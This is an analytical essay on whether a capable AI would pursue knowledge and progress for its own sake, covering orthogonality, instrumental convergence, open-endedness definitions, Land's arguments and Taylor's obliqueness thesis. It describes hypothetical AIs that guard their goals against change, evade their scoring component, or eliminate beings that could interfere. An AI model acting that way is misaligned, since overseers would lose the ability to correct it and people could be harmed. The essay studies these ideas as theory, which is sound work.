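# Would a capable AI pursue progress for its own sake, and can the value of progress be rationally justified?

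## What does it mean to want progress for its own sake?

People mostly value progress in knowledge and technology for its benefits, such as longer lives, cheaper food and less drudgery. Some also value it for its own sake, as a mathematician may care about a theorem that has no application. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask whether a highly capable AI might want knowledge, skill, technology and complexity for their own sake, independent of human purposes. They also ask whether this desire can be rationally justified, so that an AI or a person without it would be making some kind of mistake.

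An AI that pursued progress as a means to some other goal would stop when progress no longer served that goal, but one that wanted progress for its own sake could carry on long after its makers had any use for the results.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal, also called a final or intrinsic goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it serves another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses plastic production as an example of an instrumental goal, since humanity makes a great deal of plastic but not for the sake of making it.

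Two AI systems could do mathematics for different reasons. The prover wants theorems for their own sake, while the builder wants better factories and has worked out that statistics and geometry improve them. For a long time, nobody could tell the two apart by watching. Both seek more computing power, and both study obscure lemmas, which the builder knows sometimes turn out to be useful. The prover may even build factories to make computers that find proofs. Eventually, each new theorem takes more resources than any factory could gain from it. The builder then stops, but the prover continues, and would dismantle the factories if that let it prove more theorems.

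An AI can do excellent science without loving science. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Even without curiosity, the AI would study electromagnetism if that helped it make paperclips, because a competent paperclip-maker would notice the benefit as readily as a critic would. This argument assumes that the AI is competent. An agent that judged badly which inquiries would be useful might do better with a built-in taste for discovery, and that taste would then affect its work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a similar condition when it claims that, "in a well-functioning mind", instrumental goals last only while they are useful.

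What the prover wants is also ambiguous. Suppose someone gave it every theorem it would ever have found. If it wants those theorems to be known, it now has everything it wanted. If it wants to discover them itself, the gift has taken away its chance to do so. If it wants knowledge to keep growing without end, it will want more theorems than it was given. Only this last desire is for progress as such, because it is a desire for continued growth, which no particular set of results would satisfy.

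### Progress needs a standard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) treats "change" and "development" as neutral terms, but counts a step from stage A to stage B as "progress" only if B is better than A by some standard. People also use the word more loosely. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the idea, gives the example of the progress of a disease, which means only that the disease has advanced. In that sense there would be little to argue about, since any AI that does anything advances along some path. The more interesting claim is that an AI would want improvement, which requires it to have a measure of better and worse.

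The claim that an AI wants progress is incomplete without a measure of progress, because knowledge, skill, technology and complexity do not always rise together. A physicist who replaces forty ad hoc rules with one equation, for example, gains understanding but reduces complexity. Even within science, philosophers disagree over whether truth, information, explanatory power or predictive power should count as progress, and how to weigh them.

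An agent can have a standard for progress without having a destination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on science separates forward-looking goals from backward-looking ones. A traveller to San Francisco measures progress by the distance left. A pianist who wants to keep improving compares this year's playing with last year's and needs no idea of a Perfect Pianist. An agent can therefore coherently want endless progress, but it needs some way to rank later stages against earlier ones, even as the stages grow stranger.

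The philosopher Dellsén, in a paper also titled *Scientific Progress*, distinguishes progress by a thing's own aims, which he calls internal-aim progress, from progress worth having. A knife has no aims, yet sharpening improves it. A friend who is trying to ruin his health makes internal-aim progress by smoking, but nobody would say without qualification that his health had progressed. Dellsén's harshest example is a science that adopts and achieves the goal of subordinating most of humanity to a select few. An AI that scores higher every year on its own measure also makes internal-aim progress, but that doesn't show that anything good has happened.

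Progress can also happen without anyone wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* recounts the view of Turgot, the eighteenth-century French minister, that the people who moved history forward often acted from emotion or private interest. Hegel went further, arguing that an underlying logic drives history towards freedom through wars and other calamities that nobody undertook for that purpose. Few philosophers now accept Hegel's account, but people can make progress without aiming at it even if his metaphysics is wrong.

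Human-independent development is development that humans neither direct nor benefit from, and that nobody pursues on their behalf. An AI that designed cancer drugs without supervision would not qualify, because patients would benefit, but an AI that extended a branch of mathematics no human could follow or use, and did so for no human's sake, would qualify. The word "development" is meant to leave open whether any of this would be an improvement.

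### Open-endedness

Machine learning researchers have tried to say precisely what it is for a process to keep producing interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system turns out a series of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, research papers or strategies for a game, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The series is novel if, for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed at any point, there is always something harder to predict further on:

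$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always lowers the expected error about a given later artifact:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for that observer when both conditions hold. Each condition rules out a kind of noise. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, it shows nothing new. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of static stays surprising, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

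Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. A being that already knew perfect play at Go would find nothing new in the successive strategies of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, while an average player would at some point become unable to learn from them. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority, for reasons of usefulness and safety, but they allow that a system could be its own observer. They add that a superhuman system with a better memory might still judge itself open-ended after people no longer do. If its results also brought people no benefit, its development would be human-independent in a fairly exact sense, because it would continue without making any difference to people.

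Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, had proposed a weaker definition, under which a process is open-ended if it keeps producing something new to the observer from time to time, without end. They concede that an agent that sets itself to count to ever higher numbers would meet this definition if the observer were undemanding.

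Is novelty plus learnability enough? Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could go on producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their alternative, published in June 2026, starts from reward. They work with "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and earns a payout that depends on unknown facts $\theta$. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an agent's choice of action $A$ must carry for the expected reward to reach $\rho$:

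$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the mean payout of the action and $I$ is mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose time-averaged bit-equivalent keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

Most textbook problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, naming the best one takes at most three bits, however long the gambler plays. An infinite supply of machines with unrelated payouts also fails, because the useful information grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy's example of a problem that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit", amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the payout. These amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of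 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on, and the agent has to find out which. It can always gain more by learning about more switches. The result also holds in a version where the reward has a ceiling, so endless learning does not require endlessly growing reward.

This is closer to progress than a stream of learnable surprises is, because reward provides a standard for what counts as better. It is still only internal-aim progress, since the designer can reward anything. The definition also covers only bandit problems, so it leaves out worlds that the agent's actions change. The algorithm that succeeds on the switches studies a growing number of them in order to collect reward, on a schedule the designer sets, and nothing in it values learning.

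Open-endedness is a property of a process, and a process can have it without wanting anything, as biological evolution does. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was trained to win, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because its successive strategies kept surprising experts who were learning from it. An agent can also generate its own goals without being open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues call such an agent autotelic, and they note that it may draw forever on the same short list of goals, while an agent that gets every goal from outside can still be open-ended. Wanting endless discovery wouldn't guarantee open-endedness either. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, stops showing much novelty after about a month of training because its tasks and its neural network are limited.

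Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. Their argument is about what such an AI would produce, and it doesn't show what the AI would care about. The same caution applies to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which places many current systems, including language models with added memory, on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

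### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so in principle nearly any degree of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

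According to the thesis, equally brilliant minds could differ in whether they want knowledge to grow forever or don't care about progress at all.

Arbital distinguishes two strengths of the claim. The weak form is that an intelligent agent with the goal in question is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or handicapped, and that it faces no difficulty in pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The argument for the strong form is based on a thought experiment in which aliens pay people handsomely for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, so a mind that wanted them without payment should have no special trouble either.

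The weak form is hard to deny, but it is of very little use for prediction, because a mind can be possible without anyone being likely to build it. Bostrom himself warns that a goal can be logically possible without being easy to install. He bases his predictions on what designers intend, what an AI copied from a human brain might inherit, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different terminal goals to share many instrumental ones. Someone who expects competition among AI systems to favour those that love growth can accept the weak form. So can someone who expects advanced minds to reason their way to the love of knowledge, provided they mean that most such minds would, not that all must.

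### Justified in which sense?

The question "Can the value of progress be rationally justified?" combines three different demands. The builder, which has just given up mathematics because mathematics no longer improves factories, helps to distinguish them.

In the weakest sense, a pursuit is justified if it serves goals the agent already has. By that test, the builder was right to do mathematics and is now right to stop, while the prover, with different goals, is right to continue.

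A stronger demand is that progress be rationally required, meaning that no agent can reject it without making an error of reasoning. The builder's planning is flawless, but some philosophers think an agent can plan flawlessly and still have irrational preferences. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This man may be irrational without being unintelligent. Bostrom's thesis concerns only intelligence, so he takes no position on whether the man is irrational.

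Calling progress justified can also mean that it has objective value, which does not depend on what anyone wants. The theorems that the builder will now never prove may have had such value, even if the builder made no error. It might, for instance, lack the faculty needed to recognise that value. Constitutivists, by contrast, hold that some aims bind every agent because having them is part of what it is to act. If progress were such an aim, rejecting it would be an error even if no objective value existed apart from agents.

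We can't decide between these by watching an AI. Arbital describes a paperclip-making AI that rewrites its own code. It evaluates the new code by how many paperclips it will yield, and never considers whether paperclips are justified. An observer could therefore learn which programs make paperclips, but not what is worth making. Likewise, a superintelligence's choice to pursue discovery endlessly would be weak evidence that discovery is valuable, unless there were reason to think it made that choice because discovery is valuable.

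That leaves three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether an advanced AI would value progress for its own sake. This depends on training, selection and design, and evidence from real systems bears on it. The second is whether a rational agent must value progress. The evidence here is philosophical argument, and even a yes would not guarantee that the AI systems people build will be rational in the required sense. The third is whether progress is good apart from what it leads to. It might be, even if no AI ever cared about it and reason did not require any AI to. An AI might also be devoted to progress because of an accident of its training, even if reason did not require that devotion and the result had no value.

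## Would an AI keep developing whatever its goal was?

An AI that didn't value discovery for its own sake might still make discoveries for a very long time. More knowledge, sharper reasoning and better machines would help it achieve almost any terminal goal, so it would have reason to acquire them. This is an example of instrumental convergence. But the AI could reach a point where further development isn't worth the effort.

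### Reasons that almost any goal supplies

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He compared self-improvement to water finding its way downhill and thought that trying to stop it was probably futile. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he had listed four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He derived all four from the way self-improvement pushes a system towards the rational agent of economic theory, so the creativity drive does not assume a love of novelty.

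Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests a felt tug. Most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, he points out, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His own version is that some objectives raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Two of his examples are cognitive enhancement and better technology. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions, and one with better technology gets more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. An agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value its own enhancement very highly, since it could then shape the future to suit itself. (The philosopher Nick Land goes much further and claims that these instrumental drives are the only real ends.)

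In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such goals to refuelling. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to push its technology to the limits of physics and to improve its own software. They allow that it might also want to become larger or smarter as a terminal goal, but they think it would do these things without one.

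### When a capability is not worth having

The standard measure of what an agent gains by learning something is the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do by its own goals if it learns the thing before acting. Write $U(a)$ for how well action $a$ turns out and $s$ for what the agent might learn:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

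Suppose an AI can dig at only one of two sites. One holds ore worth 10, the other holds nothing, and the AI has no idea which is which. If it picks a site at random, its expected gain is 5. A survey would let it pick the right site and get 10, so the survey is worth 5. If the AI could dig at both sites for free, the survey would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change what the AI decides to do.

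In this model, as Bostrom notes, information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But the model leaves out the time, effort and storage that learning takes. It also leaves out that other agents may be able to see what an agent knows, which can weaken its bargaining position, and that some agents may want not to know certain things. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for its own expertise. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, permanently attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

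An agent can have good reason to leave even a plain irrationality uncorrected. If its probabilities are inconsistent, it could lose money to a bookmaker who offers the right set of bets, each of which looks favourable to the agent. But if it never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, it may have better uses for its time than making its beliefs consistent.

The tendency to develop technology has exceptions too. Bostrom considers a "singleton", an agent so dominant that it has no serious rivals. It might leave a technology undeveloped if it foresees no use for the technology or if development would take too many resources. It might also have a final value against the research or have promised not to do it. If it doubted that it would stay unified, it might avoid weapons that would make a breakup more dangerous. It would also have no need to win an arms race, which is one of the most common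 reasons people develop technology.

So the instrumental case supports lopsided development. A paperclip-maker has reason to study metallurgy but very little reason to study medieval poetry. The case is also weaker as a prediction than it may look. Most agents have some reason to acquire a capability that helps with most goals, but they may have much stronger reasons to do other things. An AI that wants only to sort a mailing list by tonight would benefit from faster chips, but it would not be sensible for it to design them. Bostrom's own examples of relentless growth involve agents with far-reaching goals and easy access to resources. He says that agents without the technology to expand easily may find expansion not worth the resources it takes, and that latecomers may find everything already taken.

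### Value of information in place of curiosity

People usually investigate things out of curiosity, without calculating the value of the information, so an AI without curiosity might seem bound to miss anything whose use nobody could foresee. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a curious person who pokes at an odd-looking patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. It is hard to see how a calculation would have led anyone to do that.

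They answer that curious people are already selective about what they investigate. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes them very curious, discoloured soil makes them a little curious, and waking up with a hand still attached to its wrist doesn't interest them at all. Evolution tuned these reactions to what tended to be worth attention. An AI could develop a similar policy without taking delight in any of it. It could study past cases of lucky discovery, form the general idea of information that turns out to be useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside time to look for more. It would always check the squawking, check the soil when that took little effort, and revise the policy as results came in.

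Yudkowsky and Soares also think human curiosity is rather bad at leading people to useful explanations. For a long time, people were content with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts. The mathematical explanation is far more useful, but it often bores students.

I find no gap in the argument that curiosity is unnecessary.

We can infer less from it about which mechanism a particular AI will have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use something close to pure calculation, since that wastes no effort on useless puzzles, and they think an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with something more efficient. But they don't claim this is certain. They allow that language models may end up with useful strategies mixed into their terminal goals, as humans did, and training can also build in curiosity directly.

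### When exploration ends

A similar worry is that an AI that never got bored might repeat itself forever and miss something better. The textbook answer is to balance exploration and exploitation. In a bandit problem, an agent with more slot machines than it has time to play should try some, learn how much the payouts vary, and then play the best one it has found until time runs out.

In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind once, while exploring every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Once the expected improvements had become infinitesimal, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found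 and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still wouldn't be mistaken about how to have fun, because it was never trying to have fun.

A simpler case has an exact stopping point. Suppose an agent samples options one at a time, each worth some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Each sample costs $c$, and the agent keeps the best option so far, worth $z$. Another sample helps only if it beats $z$, so the average gain is

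$$\int_z^1 (x-z)\,dx=\frac{(1-z)^2}{2}$$

The agent should continue while the expected gain from another sample is more than $c$, and stop once $z$ reaches $1-\sqrt{2c}$. With $c=0.005$, it stops at 0.9. One sample in ten beats 0.9, so reaching that point takes ten samples on average.

Higher stakes make the agent explore for longer, but it still eventually stops, like the cheesecake-eater. If it is going to use its chosen option a million times, each improvement is worth a million times as much. It then keeps sampling until it finds an option with a value of at least 0.9999, which takes ten thousand samples on average. A millionfold increase in the stakes therefore increases exploration only a thousandfold.

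Now suppose the agent uses its option only once, but each new option is also worth $b$ to it for being new. The effective cost of a sample falls to $c-b$. If $b$ is at least $c$, the agent never stops, because the novelty of the next sample always makes up for its cost. Even a weak taste for novelty is enough here, since $b$ only has to reach 0.005, half a percent of the value of a perfect option.

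An agent with no interest in novelty would also keep sampling forever if exploration had no downside ($c = 0$). Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then counts them again and again, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded and it has no better use for its resources. That agent never stops working, but few people would call its recounting progress.

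### Why an agent would refuse to become curious

Whether the sampling agent would give itself a taste for novelty, if it could, depends on whose goals we use to score the results. The table shows the average result for different values of $b$, with the penalty per sample still at 0.005.

| Taste for novelty, $b$ | Stops at | Average number of samples | Result by the original goals | Result by the new goals |
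|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.0045 | 0.97 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.00495 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 or more | never | unlimited | falls without limit | never a reason to stop |

The agent declines to acquire a taste of 0.00495 because, by its present goals, the change would cut the result from 0.90 to 0.495. After acquiring that taste, it would judge that things had gone very well and refuse to change back, but it doesn't yet have the taste when it decides.

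Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It would reject a change that made it enjoy happiness, because it can foresee that the changed version would be glad of the change but make fewer cubes. People would likewise refuse a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, however sincerely their future selves would thank them for taking it. The argument also applies to curiosity. An AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating doesn't need to love investigating, just as people don't need to love opening car doors to buy groceries, and such a love could become a distraction.

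Bostrom calls this tendency to protect one's present goals "goal-content integrity", and he gives several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises for their own sake, so that others will trust it. It might also change its goals because others want it to, or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent. It might drop part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than its likely importance justifies. People sometimes decide to have a child while expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake, though they don't particularly like children now. An AI could therefore acquire a love of knowledge if its partners insisted on one, or if it already wanted to be the sort of mind that loves knowledge. In each case, the change would have to serve its present goals.

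An agent might also misjudge which inquiries are worthwhile. If the sampling agent underestimates the gain from searching by half, it stops too early, at about 0.86, and a taste for novelty of 0.0025 would bring it back to 0.9. But to choose that number it would have to know the size of its error, and then it could just correct the error. It also loses only about 0.006 by the mistake here. An evolutionary process could install the taste without anyone understanding the error, which may be roughly what happened to humans, but then the agent would not have chosen it.

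Protecting its goals can also give an AI a reason not to develop. If it redesigns its own mind, the new version may have different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect an AI to build better versions of itself only as far as it can keep them aligned with its own preferences. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. His argument requires only that AIs act as if they had desires when they pursue their objectives, not that they really have them.

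The risk that self-improvement poses to an AI's goals depends on the change. It is small when the AI makes a calculation run faster, but could be great when it trains a successor from scratch. An AI that refused to modify itself could still prove theorems, build telescopes and invent materials, so caution about self-improvement would limit only one kind of progress.

### If there is always more to find

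The cheesecake-eater stops exploring because it runs out of improvements worth having. In *An Advent of Thought*, Kaarel Hänni (kaarelh, 2025) doubts that a mind would normally reach such a point. He calls an endeavour infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than has been done. He measures progress by significance because, by a simple count, pressing a button every day would also be infinite.

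Hänni takes mathematics to be infinite in this sense, though he admits that he gives little justification. He argues that mathematicians make progress by finding new ideas to think with, so if mathematics is infinite, the questions of how to do mathematics and how to think must be infinite too. Tools for thinking are a kind of technology, so technology is also infinite. Since technology in turn depends on mathematics throughout, he concludes that if mathematics, the question of how to think, or technology is infinite, all three are.

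In *infinitude spreads*, one of the notes in the series, Hänni points out that a task that is half tic-tac-toe and half mathematics contains something infinite, yet anyone could get halfway through it without doing any mathematics. He therefore requires the link between two endeavours to be "faithful", and offers several possible definitions of the term without choosing one.

If he is right, history won't divide into an age of thinking and an age of enjoying the results, as it does in the cheesecake story. But an endless supply of discoveries isn't enough to keep an instrumental agent going, since the sampling agent had one and still stopped. Removing the upper limit on an option's value doesn't change this. Suppose options are worth 1 on average and large values are exponentially rare. If each sample reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005, the agent stops when it finds an option worth about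 5.3 or more, which takes 200 samples on average.

An agent would have more reason to keep exploring if its discoveries improved the prospects for later ones. If each find opened up options worth between $z$ and $z+1$, the agent would gain half a unit on average from its next sample, however far it had already got, so it would never have reason to stop. Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches is a toy world of this sort, where an agent interested only in its payout always has more to learn. Hänni has something like this in mind, since he explicitly excludes endeavours with infinitely many pieces whose total importance is finite.

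Hänni concedes that importance depends on the measure, and that someone who wants a proof of one particular theorem may find mathematics finite. A commenter on the notes illustrated this with an infinite series of equally novel puzzles, where the first is worth half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. The novelty never runs out, but the points add up to one. If solving each puzzle used up 0.005 points, an agent that wanted points would solve only the first seven, while one that wanted novelty might never stop.

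Hänni considers minds that would be happy to stop developing. For example, one might launch simple probes to turn the galaxy's planets into diamond, then eliminate every intelligent being that could interfere, including itself. He thinks such values are strange and unlikely, and that almost any values would give a mind reason to keep growing more capable, partly because its projects keep raising new problems. He also thinks minds commonly have projects aimed at becoming smarter, much as humanity already cares about mathematics and science partly for their own sake. This second reason assumes some love of progress, so it can't show that an AI without any would keep developing. Hänni says he is typically at least 85% confident in his individual claims, but he worries that he is wrong about all of it.

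Another commenter disputed that improvement in thinking has to go on forever. The commenter granted that there may be endless things to learn and endless strategies for learning them, but argued that a simple, fixed learning algorithm could find them all, as the one that the genome builds into the human brain seems to do. AlphaZero was far better than any human even though nobody found its ideal settings. If those settings had halved the 40 million practice games it needed, they would have saved perhaps twelve hours. On this view, an AI could stop redesigning its basic machinery quite early and still go on learning.

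Hänni replied that adult mathematicians think with much more than a newborn has, so the machinery that matters keeps being rebuilt. Another commenter objected that nobody has written down the brain's supposed algorithm. Elsewhere Hänni has written that any rich thinking skill probably has no ceiling, or none that a real system could approach. But an agent can have room to improve without having a reason to. It may always be possible to build a better chess engine, but an AI that has already beaten every opponent it will ever face gains nothing by building one.

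If an AI has no love of discovery, whether it keeps developing depends largely on whether its goal keeps producing new problems. An AI that wants titanium cubes has a fixed target and could plausibly learn nearly everything useful about making them. An AI that wants to keep a living world free of disease would face new pathogens for as long as life kept evolving, so it might have reason to keep doing biology for just as long.

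## Does intelligence by its nature seek more intelligence?

The cheesecake-eater and the cube-maker treat intelligence as a tool, improving their minds only for as long as that helps them reach their goals. Nick Land, a British philosopher who blogged about AI in the 2010s, thought any mind capable of remaking itself would want more intelligence for its own sake, whatever goals people tried to give it. He didn't expect human concerns to survive the process.

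### Land's argument

Land's target is the orthogonality thesis. He spread his case against it over several short posts, and it comes to something like this:

1. Every end in nature began as a means to something else.
2. The only real purposes are therefore Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and gaining resources.
3. The drive to improve intelligence reinforces itself, because a more intelligent mind is better at improving its intelligence.
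4. A mind that serves an outside goal has to divert effort to that goal, or avoid changes that might endanger it.
5. Minds that don't hold back in this way will outcompete those that do.
6. So the minds that prevail will be those that pursue intelligence as an end.

The argument starts from Land's claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that anything wanted for its own sake was first useful for something else and then outgrew that use. For example, animals that enjoyed sugar got more calories, so evolution made sweetness enjoyable, and people now eat sweets for the enjoyment even when the calories harm them. Pollack quotes the claim in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post critical of Land, and grants that it may be true if nature is all there is. Justice, honour and love would then be adaptations that people mistake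 for abstract truths. But Land also claims that nobody will ever find purposes outside nature, which Pollack calls a statement of faith. Pollack also points out that if there are no higher purposes, he is free to choose any goal he likes, such as loving his neighbour.

If means can become ends, as Land assumes, it is hard to accept that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes. A means that has become an end can stop serving its original purpose, as the desire for sweets can. We should therefore expect many ends that are not Omohundro drives, and humans do have many.

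The claim about self-reinforcement has a different weakness. A mind that gets better at improving itself doesn't necessarily want to improve itself more. Similarly, compound interest grows savings at the same rate whether the saver loves money or only wants a pension.

Land thought history showed that nobody can hold a mind to an outside goal. Evolution failed to keep humans devoted to reproduction, and Moses had little more success in getting people to obey his commandments. Land even suggested that large, independent brains took so long to evolve because they are so hard to enslave. A simpler explanation is that brains take a lot of energy to grow and run, so they benefit only animals that can make good use of them. The human case does show that a mind can escape the goal that shaped it. But people who stopped caring about reproduction took up religion, football and gardening as well as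 mathematics, and very few tried to maximise intelligence.

### The will to think

Writers on AI often illustrate goal protection with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. Land thought this example was too easy. In his essay "Will-to-Think", he replaced the pill with one that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land called the desire to take this pill the will to think. He argued that anyone who refuses it must trust something else more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and that this position undermines itself because people have to rely on intelligence to defend it or even consider it.

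One commenter objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what it would mean to subvert his values.

Land's question is also about what to trust as a guide, and people usually want a guide because they want to get somewhere. Trusting a map more than her sense of direction doesn't make a hiker want more and more maps. Gandhi might take the pill because he wants to do right and expects that being more intelligent would help him know what that involves. He would then value intelligence as a means to doing right.

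Considering whether to think more about something does not commit anyone to thinking without limit. For example, someone can spend an evening considering whether to do a doctorate and decide against it.

Land's argument succeeds against anyone who hopes to settle their values without thinking at all. A medieval farmer couldn't have had an opinion on gene editing without first learning what a gene was. An agent that wants its values to cover unfamiliar things has to keep thinking, but only as much as those things require.

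### Does being intelligent involve wanting more intelligence?

Land's argument combines two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The conceptual claim is that a sufficiently intelligent mind must want more intelligence simply because it is intelligent. The selection claim is that minds that don't want more intelligence may be possible, but minds that do will prevail over them.

Land supported the conceptual claim by arguing that thinking never happens unless something drives it. This is true, but the drive needn't be a love of thinking. A person who wants coffee may think hard about how to work an unfamiliar coffee machine. Land's defenders could define intelligence to require wanting more intelligence, but then we would only need another word for a paperclip-maker's brilliance, and the definition wouldn't help us predict what the paperclip-maker would do.

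One of Land's defenders offers an inductive argument. Curiosity seems to rise with intelligence from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human. But the four animals all come from the same evolutionary process, which favored curiosity in animals that could benefit from what they learned. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about minds that people design or train.

A commenter sympathetic to Land described how a mind might escape the goal it was given. Suppose one part scores possible futures by a simple rule, while other parts make plans. If the planning parts become much more capable and the scoring part doesn't, they may develop drives of their own and find ways around the scores. Many defenders of orthogonality worry about something like this, which they call an inner alignment failure. It could explain how an AI would lose its original goal, but the new drives could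 be for almost anything.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) states the conceptual claim more precisely as what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, which holds that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She rejects it. Under the standard theory of ideal rationality, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. But the theory doesn't specify what the agent should value, or how probable it should consider claims that nobody can test. Two agents could be perfectly rational by this theory and still want different things. The conceptual claim therefore fails unless rationality requires something that the theory leaves out.

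### Values that change without converging

Taylor also rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve any goal without extra difficulty. Her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that agents' values tend to change as their intelligence grows, but don't all become the same. On this view, we can't neatly separate a mind's values from the beliefs that improve with thought.

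One of Taylor's reasons is that agents state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and learning can change those beliefs. Suppose someone's deepest wish is to keep the sun moving around the Earth, and then he learns that it never did. He could try to preserve the appearance of a moving sun, keep the Earth turning, or give up the wish. His original wish doesn't determine which he should choose. Taylor expects a paperclip-maker to face similar problems, since "paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level but an increasingly awkward one for a mind that understands matter much better. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts, and says she would change her mind on this argument if someone found one.

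Taylor also argues that observers can't always tell an agent's beliefs from its values. Write $P(w)$ for the probability an agent gives to the world being in state $w$, and $U(a,w)$ for how much it values the result of action $a$ in that state. Choose some event $e$, and let $[e(w)]$ be 1 if the event happens in $w$ and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a second agent with these beliefs and values:

$$P'(w)\propto P(w)\,(1+[e(w)]),\qquad U'(a,w)=\frac{U(a,w)}{1+[e(w)]}$$

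The second agent considers the event more likely and cares correspondingly less about what happens if it occurs. The two differences cancel out, so both agents always choose the same actions.

For example, suppose one person thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance of rain. To her, carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and −4 if it doesn't, so she gains 1 on average by taking it. Another person thinks the chance of rain is 2 in 3, but to him the umbrella is worth only 3 if it rains and still −4 if it doesn't. He gains 2/3 on average, so he takes an umbrella too. If both multiplied these values by the same positive number, both would still take an umbrella.

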